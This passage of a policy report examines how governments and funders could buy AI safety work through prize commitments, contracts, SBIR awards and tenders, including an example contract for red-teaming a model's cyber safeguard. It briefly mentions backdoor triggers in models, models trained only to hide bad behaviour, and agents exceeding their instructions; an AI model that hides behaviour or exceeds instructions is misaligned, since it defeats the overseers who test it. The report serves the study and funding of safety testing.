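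Better evidence on unfinished products comes from the Covid-19 pandemic, when the US government promised Pfizer $2 billion for 100 million doses if regulators authorised its vaccine. But Pfizer could also expect enormous demand from other countries, so its response is a poor guide to how firms would react to a promise from the only likely buyer. Kremer and colleagues warn that politics tends to favour nearly finished products, since their makers have more reason to lobby and politicians want results while still in office. They suggest launching several commitments together, with a mix of short-term and distant goals.

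### Carbon removal

Frontier, a group of companies that pays to remove carbon dioxide from the air, has applied the idea to earlier-stage technologies. It launched in 2022 with a plan to spend about $1 billion by 2030. New funding raised the total to $1.8 billion, according to Frontier's *$915M in new funding to drive carbon removal's next phase of growth* (2026), with buyers including Stripe, Google, Shopify and Anthropic.

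Frontier gives some young companies research grants or pays them in advance for their first tonnes of carbon removal. Larger suppliers can sign an "offtake", a binding agreement in which buyers pay an agreed price only after the supplier removes the carbon. NULIFE, which turns biological waste into oil and stores it in salt caverns, received an advance payment in 2024. After it had delivered more than half of that order, Frontier's buyers signed a $44.2 million offtake for another 122,000 tonnes, or about $362 per tonne (Frontier, 2025). Frontier's *Annual update 2025* reports that offtakes made up $254 million of the $264 million contracted that year, so most of the money now depends on delivery.

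By October 2026, Frontier's buyers had contracted for 1,835,427 tonnes of carbon removal for $679 million, and suppliers had delivered 91,837 tonnes, or 5% (Frontier's *Progress*). More than two-thirds of those deliveries had come since November 2025. Many contracts run for years and plants take time to build, so the low share isn't by itself a sign of failure, though Frontier warns that some tonnes may never arrive. Latitude Media's *Frontier just backed a startup pitching CDR plus energy to data centers* reported that only about 2.5% of the tonnes sold in the wider industry had reached buyers.

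The contracts average $370 per tonne. At that price, $1.8 billion would buy about 4.9 million tonnes, while Frontier hopes for an industry that removes billions of tonnes a year. Frontier estimates that most methods could eventually cost between $60 and $200 per tonne. It counts hundreds of carbon removal companies today, up from about a dozen in 2022, and says that independent registries now verify deliveries. Frontier has an interest in presenting this as progress, and other buyers contributed to the growth.

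One of those buyers, Microsoft, bought roughly 90% of all carbon removal credits in 2025, according to *Reflecting on Progress*, a review of that year's market. Its share was lower in the first quarter of 2026. *Carbon removal posts record Q1 in 2026* attributed 1 million of the 2.3 million tonnes contracted that quarter to Microsoft and the rest to more than 113 other buyers. Suppliers would still be in trouble if Microsoft changed its plans. Vaccines protect the people who receive them, whereas a company that pays to remove a tonne of carbon gets only a tiny part of the benefit. For this reason, Frontier's new purchasing policy is to favour places where governments seem likely to pay, or to make polluters pay, once its own contracts end.

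### Which safety products could a funder buy by the unit?

A safety funder would need a unit to count, a specification that suppliers can design for, and a test of whether each product meets it. The funder would also need users who want the product and a source of demand after the subsidy ends.

| Product | Unit | Specification | Test | Who would use it | Demand after the subsidy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
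| Pneumococcal vaccine | A dose | Written and detailed | Clinical trials and expert approval | Health services | Governments and Gavi |
| Carbon removal | A tonne | Clear | Measurement, still improving | Companies with climate goals | Depends on policy |
| Devices that prevent training | An installed device | Early designs | No agreed test yet | Data centres, if governments require it | Needs a law or treaty |
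| Security hardware | An installed device | Possible for narrow functions | Measurements and attempted attacks | AI developers and data centres | Exists in part |
| Independent audits | A completed audit | Can list the checks but not ensure their quality | A second team repeats some checks | Developers, regulators and customers | Needs a law or demanding customers |
| Alignment research | None | None that covers the whole goal | None that is reliable | AI developers | Unclear |

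A promise to buy suits software less well than the physical products in the table. Once a company has written a trigger scanner, another copy costs almost nothing, so there is no factory to pay for. A subsidy for every hospital that adopts the scanner could still reward a useful design, but the supplier might collect it by giving copies to hospitals that never run them. Paying for each AI model a hospital scans, and asking the hospital to pay part of the cost, would make that harder.

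### Devices that stop data centres training models

Delaney thinks the most promising subject for a safety prize is tools for verifying how people use computing power, because funders can describe in technical detail what they need. He suggests, among other things, an advance market commitment for devices that restrict existing data centres to inference (running finished models). The AI Futures Project, a research group, has argued for such restrictions. If governments agreed to pause or slow the training of more powerful models, each would want evidence that the others were complying, while people could still use existing models.

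Engineers have made some progress on a specification. MIRI's *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* describes a design for equipment that a data centre could add to its existing machines. Devices on the network would record what the machines were doing. A verifier would randomly sample records that the operator could no longer change, and repeat the computations on separate trusted computers to see whether the results matched. If 1% of the records concealed forbidden work, a sample of 500 would include at least one of them 99.3% of the time. Sampling would miss work that never appeared in the records, so the design also includes physical monitoring, an accounting of computing power and wipes of the machines' memory.

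A supplier could not yet build to this design and be sure of payment. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) concludes that governments could verify the regulation of data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort, which would include developing and installing special hardware and building a data centre that both sides trust to run the checks. Unlike a vaccine, the devices would also face an opponent, since a government that wanted to cheat would look for weaknesses in them. The buyer would therefore need to have the devices tested repeatedly for weaknesses after the initial approval, and would need a rule for who pays to replace a design that fails.

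Data centres also have little reason to want the product. At the rental price of $3.39 an hour given earlier, a machine with eight H100 chips can earn about $238,000 a year. If a ban on training cut that by a tenth, the owner would lose almost $24,000 a year, more than twice the device's price in the example, so even a free device would be unattractive. Asking owners to pay a small share would not test whether the devices work, because the benefit goes to rival governments, which would have to judge the devices and agree to rely on them.

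A payment per installed device has to be high because no law or treaty yet requires the devices. Suppose there is only a one-in-five chance that governments will require 10,000 of them. The company would need $30,000 for each one, because it has to recover its $50 million investment from sales that probably won't happen. The funder would pay $300 million if governments agreed and nothing otherwise, or $60 million on average. The funder could instead pay $50 million for a working design first and buy the devices at cost only if governments agreed, which would also cost $60 million on average. This would remove the supplier's four-in-five chance of losing its investment for political reasons, and a working design might make an agreement more likely.

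A promise to buy unused devices would also protect the supplier, but it could leave the funder with a large stock of them. Delaney's other suggestion, a prize for a working prototype that meets cost and quality targets, therefore looks better for now. An advance market commitment would become more useful once governments had agreed on the rules and the main problem was making enough devices.

### Security hardware and audits

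Security hardware has more willing users, since AI developers want to prevent rivals from stealing their models. Some of its functions are also easy to measure, such as limiting how fast data leaves a group of machines. At a limit of one megabyte a second, copying a one-terabyte model would take more than 11 days, which would give the owner time to notice. Testers could check the limit under heavy traffic and then try to get around it.

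The funder would have to show that its subsidy led to extra purchases, because large developers might buy such devices anyway. It could pay only for smaller data centres, or only for protection beyond what developers already install. It would also need a common standard, so that the supplier doesn't depend on a single customer. If several operators agreed on the same connections and tests, a promise to subsidise the first few thousand devices could get a factory built sooner.

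Independent audits, in which outsiders examine a developer's models and safety practices, are easy to count. A shortage of trained auditors limits their supply, much as a shortage of factories limits the supply of vaccines. A funder could promise an auditing company a fixed price for 20 audits a year if it hired and trained enough people. But paying per audit rewards speed, and an auditor that developers choose has a reason to be lenient. Asking developers to share the cost could make this worse, because they might be happy to pay for an audit that finds no problems.

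The funder could choose the auditors itself and have a second team repeat part of each audit, but it would still need the developers' permission to see what matters. There are only a few frontier developers, so an ordinary contract, perhaps from a government, would often be simpler than creating a market. A commitment would make more sense if a law or large customers required audits from hundreds of AI companies and there were too few auditors to do them.

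### Why open-ended alignment research doesn't fit

A comment on *How to start an advance market commitment (AMC)* mentions a group considering a commitment for "AI safety credits". A credit for alignment research would need a unit of measurement, like the tonne in carbon credits, and no such unit exists. One paper might solve a serious problem while ten others repeat what people already know. Paying for each paper or experiment would also give researchers a reason to split their work into small pieces.

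Payment by use would also reward the wrong products. Snyder gave Kudymowa and colleagues the example of an Ebola vaccine that stops an outbreak so quickly that few people need it. Its maker would sell fewer doses than the maker of a worse vaccine. Similarly, a training method that removed a dangerous behaviour for good might earn less than a monitoring service that developers had to buy every month. A lump sum would suit the training method better, since developers need to learn it only once.

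Asking users to pay part of the price, the usual protection against a poor specification, would not help much with AI safety products. A health ministry can see whether fewer children get pneumonia, but an AI developer might unknowingly pay for a method that only teaches its model to hide bad behaviour.

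## When should a government buy safety research by contract?

Governments often need something narrow, such as a test of one safeguard on one company's model, and they can hire a team to do it. An advance market commitment, by contrast, is meant for products that many people will use. Under a contract, the team can work under a confidentiality agreement, the developer knows who will see its model, and the government can hire the same people again when the next model comes out. The contract still has to specify who pays if the work costs more than expected or fails.

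### Who bears which risk

Under a fixed-price contract, the buyer pays an agreed sum for a deliverable, whatever the supplier spends. Under a cost-reimbursement contract, the buyer pays the supplier's allowable costs, usually with an added fee and a ceiling on the total. Milestone payments divide a project into stages, each with its own fixed price.

| | If the work costs more than expected | If the method fails | What the buyer must check |
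|---|---|---|---|
| **Fixed price** | The supplier pays | The supplier pays if it promised a working product; the buyer pays if it ordered a study | The deliverable |
| **Cost reimbursement** | The buyer pays, up to the ceiling | The buyer pays | The supplier's accounts |
| **Milestone payments** | The supplier pays within each stage | The buyer has paid for the finished stages, and the supplier pays for the unfinished one | Evidence for each milestone |

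The choice of deliverable matters as much as the form of payment. A supplier paid a fixed price for a working deception detector bears the research risk, but the buyer bears it if the contract is for a report on whether a detector works. For safety tests, a report is usually the better deliverable because the tester's pay does not depend on the result. A tester paid more if a safeguard passed would have a reason to test it gently, and one paid more if it failed would have a reason to exaggerate small flaws.

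Milestones are most useful when early work reveals how hard a project is. Suppose a tool is worth $450,000 to an agency and will cost either $200,000 or $600,000 to build, with equal probability. Ignoring fees and compensation for risk, the agency pays $400,000 on average under either a fixed price or cost reimbursement, for an average gain of $50,000. Now suppose the first $50,000 of work reveals the true cost. With a milestone at that point, the agency can stop if the rest would cost $550,000 and continue if it would cost $150,000. It then spends $125,000 on average and gets the tool half the time, for an average gain of $100,000.

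This works only if the agency can find out how hard the project really is. A supplier may claim that an easy project has turned out to be hard, so the agency needs somebody who can judge the early results. A prize can also include interim payments, but its sponsor doesn't choose the team or decide when the team should stop.

### NASA's commercial cargo programme

In 2006, NASA needed a new way to supply the International Space Station because it was about to retire the space shuttle. It promised companies fixed sums for reaching milestones such as raising private money, passing a design review or completing a test flight. The companies designed their own spacecraft and paid the rest of the cost.

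NASA first chose SpaceX and Rocketplane Kistler. Rocketplane Kistler could have earned $207 million, but it failed to raise the private money it had promised. NASA ended the agreement in 2007 after paying about $32 million, and offered $170 million to a replacement, Orbital Sciences. One of the milestones Rocketplane Kistler missed was financial, so NASA could see the company was in trouble long before there was a rocket to test.

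SpaceX's capsule reached the station in 2012 and Orbital's in 2013. NASA paid SpaceX $396 million and Orbital $288 million for development, and each company covered more than half of its own development costs. The failed partner received less than 5% of the roughly $716 million NASA paid the three companies.

The companies stood to earn more than the milestone payments. In December 2008, well before either capsule had flown, NASA gave SpaceX and Orbital contracts worth $3.5 billion to deliver cargo, and SpaceX could also sell launches to satellite operators. Few AI safety teams could expect such customers, so a government that asked them to cover half the cost would mostly attract companies with another source of income.

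### Other transaction agreements

NASA made the development deals under a power to sign agreements that are neither procurement contracts nor grants. The Defense Department has a similar power and calls these agreements other transaction agreements. Standard federal purchasing rules don't apply to them, so officials and suppliers can negotiate the terms from scratch, including who owns the inventions and how the supplier keeps its accounts. Congress first gave this power to DARPA in 1989. *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security through Collaborative Contracts* (2025) reports that the agency's first agreement gave $4 million to a start-up that later designed an extremely fast microchip.

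The law, the U.S. Code's *Authority of the Department of Defense to carry out certain prototype projects*, allows such an agreement for a prototype if it meets any one of four conditions:

- A non-profit research institution or a "nontraditional" defence contractor plays a significant part.
- All the significant participants outside the government are small businesses or nontraditional contractors.
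- Sources outside the federal government pay at least a third of the cost.
- A senior official finds that exceptional circumstances justify the agreement.

A prototype can be a proof of concept or a new use of commercial technology, so a tool for monitoring AI agents could qualify. If the department chose the team competitively and the team completes the prototype, the department can award it the production contract without another competition. Che and colleagues recommend a similar arrangement, in which the prospect of a follow-on contract rewards the innovator. According to Crowell & Moring's *The FY 2026 National Defense Authorization Act*, Congress has since also made it easier to award follow-on contracts for commercial products without competition under other kinds of contract.

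The lighter rules also give auditors less access. Agreements worth more than $5 million must normally let the head of the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, examine the supplier's records. But this does not apply to a company that has had no other agreement with audit rights in the previous year, which would exempt many young AI companies.

GAO's *Other Transaction Agreements* (2025) reports that the Defense Department committed over $18 billion through these agreements in the 2024 financial year, up from $1.8 billion in 2016. The department doesn't know how many prototypes led to production. It told Congress that 48 standard production contracts had followed prototype agreements, but GAO found that only seven of the 48 were standard production contracts. In a sample of 18 weapons programmes, ten had switched or planned to switch to standard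 contracts after the prototype stage, partly because officials wanted to see more of the suppliers' costs.

GAO also found that ten recipients accounted for 57% of the money between 2021 and 2024, but this overstates the concentration because four of them manage groups of companies and pass most of the money on. The other six received 18% directly. A more serious problem is that the department can't say how much reached the newcomers that the agreements are supposed to attract. Microsoft counts as a nontraditional contractor and received $1.7 billion. An AI safety programme with the same eligibility rule could spend its whole budget on large technology companies and still report that it had reached beyond the usual suppliers.

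Agencies can also offer prizes. DARPA gained this power in 1999 and all federal agencies in 2010, according to the National Academies' workshop summary *The Role of Inducement Prizes* (2020). Jason Crusan, a former NASA official, told the workshop that fixed-price contracts work best when the agency can specify the deliverables and dates. He preferred prizes when the agency can describe a problem and private customers may want the solution. Richard Dunn, DARPA's former general counsel, said the Defense Department can pay a prize winner, or another competitor, to develop the technology further. An agency could therefore hold a contest to find hidden triggers in models and then hire the best team to scan its own.

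### Small business awards

The US government's main programme for research at small companies is Small Business Innovation Research (SBIR). Eleven agencies must each set aside for it 3.2% of the research money they spend outside government. A company first applies for a Phase 1 award to show that an idea could work, and the winners can apply for a larger Phase 2 award to develop it. In the Energy Department's programme, the maximum awards in 2019 were $200,000 for Phase 1 and $1.1 million for Phase 2. In Phase 3, the company gets no SBIR money and sells the result, sometimes to the agency.

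The programme lapsed on 30 September 2025. Crowell & Moring's *SBIR/STTR Programs Reauthorized After Six-Month Lapse* (2026) says the lapse stopped new awards across the government. President Trump signed a law on 13 April 2026 that restored the programme until September 2031. The Congressional Research Service's *Small Business Research Programs Reauthorized After Six-Month Lapse* (2026) describes a new award of up to $30 million for companies that have already won a Phase 2 award and can match the money from other sources. From the 2027 financial year, agencies must limit how many proposals one company can submit.

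Howell (2019), in *Analysis of the U.S. Department of Energy's Energy Efficiency & Renewable Energy*, studied over 4,500 companies that applied to two of the department's offices between 1995 and 2013. Officials ranked the applicants in each competition without knowing how many would win, so Howell could compare companies just above the cutoff with otherwise similar companies just below it. This method, called a regression discontinuity design, comes close to a random experiment.

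| Outcome | Effect of Phase 1 (up to $150,000 in 2013) | Effect of Phase 2 (up to $1 million in 2013) |
|---|---|---|
| Patents, weighted by later citations | About 250% more | About 100% more |
| Employees | 19% more | No significant effect |
| Revenue | 15% more | No significant effect |
| Average wages | 11% more | No significant effect |

*Financing Innovation* (Howell 2017) reports that a Phase 1 award also roughly doubled a company's chance of raising venture capital. The Phase 2 estimates are less reliable because the competitions had too few applicants for a comparison of companies near the cutoff. The method used instead should make Phase 2 look better than it was, which makes the small effects more striking.

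Part of the explanation may be who applied. In NBER's *Mechanisms and Impacts of Innovation Policy*, Howell notes that almost 40% of Phase 1 winners didn't apply for Phase 2, and that these were disproportionately companies that had raised venture capital. The rules barred companies from changing their business strategy or being mostly owned by investors. According to NYU Stern's *SBIR Grants Boost Successful Outcomes for Clean-Energy Startups*, Howell concludes that many one-off awards to small, young companies may do more for innovation than fewer large ones.

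Applying for a Phase 1 award can take one or two employees two months of full-time work. At $75 an hour, two months of one person's time costs about $25,000. The average competition had 11 applicants and 1.7 winners, so if every application took one person two months, the applicants together would spend about $275,000 competing for $255,000 in awards.

The eligibility rules help AI safety by barring companies with 500 or more employees, which keeps out the large frontier developers. But applicants must also be for-profit companies, which excludes many of the best-known outside safety teams because they are non-profits or university groups. A smaller, related programme pays for joint projects between small companies and research institutions.

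### Letting companies propose the topic

In most of its SBIR competitions, the Air Force used to request something very specific, such as a replacement for silver paint on advanced aircraft. In 2018, it added Open competitions, in which companies could propose any technology they thought it might need. The change responded to concern that the big defence contractors had become less inventive. Microeconomic Insights' *How to get Better Innovation by Opening up R&D Procurement* estimates that these contractors' innovation, measured by patents and citations, was about 15% higher than that of similar companies in 1976 but 15% to 40% lower by 2019.

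*Opening up Military Innovation* (Howell, Rathje and colleagues, 2024) compared the Open competitions with the Conventional ones that ran alongside them. Three evaluators scored each proposal independently, and the budget determined the cutoff. The main sample contained 2,283 companies that applied between 2017 and 2019 and had never won an SBIR award. Open awards paid about $50,000 for three months, compared with $150,000 for nine months for Conventional awards.

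| Later outcome for the company | Effect of an Open award | Effect of a Conventional award |
|---|---|---|
| A defence contract outside SBIR | 11.4 percentage points more likely | No significant effect |
| Venture capital | 12 points more likely | No significant effect |
| A patent | 8.9 points more likely | Less likely, on weak evidence |
| A highly original patent | 7 points more likely | No significant effect |
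| More SBIR awards | No effect | More likely, on weak evidence |

These figures imply that twenty Open awards, costing about $1 million in total, would lead to roughly two more companies winning a defence contract. The margin of error is wide, so the true number could be quite different. A later contract also might not involve the technology that the award paid for. Jason Rathje, one of the study's four authors, directed the Air Force office that ran the Open programme, though the other three were academics.

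The Open competitions attracted younger companies, and more companies from places like Silicon Valley, but these differences don't seem to fully explain the better results. Howell and colleagues found that the results hardly changed when they controlled for companies' age, size and technology. Among Conventional topics, winning an award led to more and better patents when the topic was less specific. Among 507 companies that had applied to a Conventional competition before an Open one, an Open award still raised the chance of a later defence contract by about 15 percentage points. Under the researchers' most pessimistic assumptions, unmeasured differences between applicants could account for about half of the gap in defence contracts and venture capital.

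Openness seems to have mattered because companies knew about technologies that the Air Force had not thought to ask for. A company could adapt something it was already developing for private customers and then use the award to show investors that the military was interested.

A safety agency could copy the approach by asking for any tool that would help its staff notice when an AI agent exceeds its instructions. Companies with security products would have good reason to apply because they could sell the same tool to businesses. The approach is weaker for research with no commercial use, such as work on why training sometimes gives a model the wrong goals. An Open award for that research would work more like a small grant.

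### What governments buy in AI safety

The European Commission's AI Office, which oversees general-purpose AI models under the EU's AI Act, has bought safety testing through an ordinary public tender. The Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77* reports that the €9.08 million tender had six lots. Five covered types of risk: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; harmful manipulation; and wider harm to society. *Your AI safety org could get EU funding up to €9.08M* lists the CBRN and loss-of-control lots at €1.8 million each and the cyberattack lot at €2 million. The whole tender was worth about what Anthropic spent on computing every four hours in the second quarter of 2026.

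A group led by FAR.AI won the weapons lot. *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* lists the group's deliverables as threat models, benchmarks and assessments of frontier models. A buyer can describe all of these in advance, even though nobody knows what the assessments will find. Technopolis Group's *AI safety project work the European Commission's AI Office* (2026) announces a consulting firm's similar work on risks to society.

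Unlike most funders, the Commission has the power under the AI Act to request access to a general-purpose model to evaluate it, and to appoint independent experts to help. A contractor working for the Commission can therefore, at least in principle, examine a model whose developer would have refused the same team if it had asked on its own.

New testing tools made under the tender will be private to the Commission, according to the European Commission's *Artificial Intelligence Act* notice. Secrecy keeps developers from training their models on the tests. It also keeps other governments from using the tools and outside researchers from finding mistakes in them, so the public gets less for its money. The Commission could reduce this loss by publishing each test after replacing it.

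Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) also uses contracts for smaller jobs. The Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Commissioned Review of AISI's Risk Assessment Methodologies* describes one worth about £64,000. Some of AISI's grants look rather like contracts. According to AISI's *Grants*, its Challenge Fund pays researchers monthly, after they have done the work and reported on their milestones, and pays in advance only in exceptional cases.

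Before the research organisation SecureBio joined FAR.AI's group, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) hired it to develop biological tests (SecureBio, 2026). CAISI has relied on voluntary agreements for access to the models themselves. In 2024, when CAISI had a different name, Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to let it test their major new models before and after release. Such agreements cost the government little, but a company can decline to renew them.

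In its largest deals with frontier developers, the Pentagon mainly bought capabilities. In mid-2025 it signed agreements worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI to develop uses of AI for national security. The agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI were prototype other transaction agreements. Early in 2026, Anthropic refused to drop its bans on using its models for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon then declared the company a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic challenged the decision in court.

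The dispute matters for safety contracts because a government can simultaneously buy a developer's AI, regulate the developer and fund tests of its models. If the two disagree about one of these, the developer may stop cooperating on the others. A testing contract should therefore be separate from any contract to supply AI, and should state what happens if the developer cuts off access.

### An example contract

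Suppose an agency wants to know how well a safeguard stops a closed model from helping with cyberattacks. It pays an outside team of four a total of $600,000 for nine months of work. The developer signs a separate access agreement.

| Stage | Milestone | Evidence | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Months 1–2 | A test plan and working access | An independent expert approves the plan, and the team runs a trial test | $120,000 |
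| Months 3–6 | The main tests | A second team repeats a random 10% of them from the records | $300,000 |
| Months 7–9 | A retest after the developer's fixes, and a final report | The report answers every question in the plan | $180,000 |

The agency pays half of each stage's price when the stage starts and half when the team reaches the milestone. If costs match these prices, the team never needs more than $150,000 of its own money. If the agency paid only at the milestones, the team would need $300,000 by the end of the sixth month, which could exclude a small organisation.

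The price is the same whether or not the safeguard works, and the plan sets how many times the team must try to break it. If 300 independent attempts all fail, we can be 95% confident that the true success rate for attempts of that kind is below 1%. With 3,000 failed attempts, the limit falls to 0.1%. These limits don't apply to methods the team didn't try, so the contract reserves a month of the second stage for new attacks that the team invents along the way.

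**Access.** The developer provides two versions of the model, the one customers use and one with the safeguard turned off, so that the team can tell whether an attack failed because of the safeguard or because the model lacked the skill. The developer keeps both versions unchanged until the main tests are over and agrees not to train on the team's questions. If it suspends access for more than ten working days, the agency pays the team's salaries for up to a month while they look for a solution.

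The team may publish its methods and results 90 days after reporting them to the developer. The developer can ask to remove trade secrets or details that would help an attacker, but an independent reviewer decides whether to remove them. Neither the developer nor the agency can block a short summary of how many attempts succeeded and whether the developer fixed the problem.

The agency or the team can end the contract after any stage without penalty. If the developer never provides proper access, the agency spends at most $120,000. If the developer replaces the model halfway through, the agency can move the remaining tests to the new one at the same price or pay for the work done so far. The team keeps the right to publish what it has already found.

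A prize could pay for some of this work, as OpenAI's jailbreak bounties do, but it would reward only successful attacks. The agency also wants a record of failed attacks and a retest after the fix.

### Incumbents and delay

A team that has tested one model will usually test the next one better. It knows the developer's systems, its staff may have security clearance, and the developer has learned to trust it. The prospect of another contract also gives the team a reason to be careful, as the prospect of another grant does for researchers. The same advantages make the team hard to replace, and it may become reluctant to upset the agency or the developer.

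The SBIR evidence gives some reason to worry about repeat winners. In the Energy Department's programme, the effect of an award on patents fell by about 20% for each award a company had won before. In the Air Force, the clearest benefit of winning a Conventional award was a better chance of winning another. However, experience probably matters more for a service like testing models than for invention, so an agency shouldn't exclude previous winners altogether.

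The agency could instead pay to keep a rival in business. Suppose a newcomer would have to spend $100,000 to learn how to test a developer's models. Without losing the contract, the existing team can then charge nearly $100,000 a year more than its costs, or almost $500,000 over five years. If the agency pays once to train a second team, competition could remove most of that markup. The second team can also do useful work by repeating a sample of the first team's tests, as in the example contract.

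Slow procurement is a larger problem in AI than in most fields, because a model can be out of date before anyone has signed a contract to test it. The following times don't all measure the same thing, but they show the rough range.

| Process | Time taken |
|---|---|
| UK direct award to produce the International AI Safety Report, 2025 | 26 days from public notice to award notice |
| Air Force open topics, 2020 | 72 days on average to a contract |
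| AISI Challenge Fund grants, 2025 | Up to about 10 weeks from application to decision |
| EU safety tender, 2025–26 | More than five months from the bid deadline to a winner's announcement |

The British dates come from the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *International Resource* (2025) and the matching award notice, and the Air Force average comes from AFVentures (2021). BABL AI's *EU AI Office Opens €9 Million Tender for GPAI Safety Monitoring* gives the EU tender's deadline as 25 August 2025, and SecureBio announced on 3 February 2026 that it had been selected. The British award was quick because the department chose a supplier without an open competition, but that is also the easiest way to keep favouring the same organisation.

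An agency can avoid some of this trade-off by holding the competition for the work before it knows which model it will test. It could choose four or five teams every two years, agree on prices, confidentiality and publication rights with each, and then order individual tests as developers announce new models. The slow part would be over before a release, and the agency could send each order to whichever team has the right skills and no ties to the developer. It should leave a place open for new teams between competitions, because the best testers may start work after the agency draws up its list.
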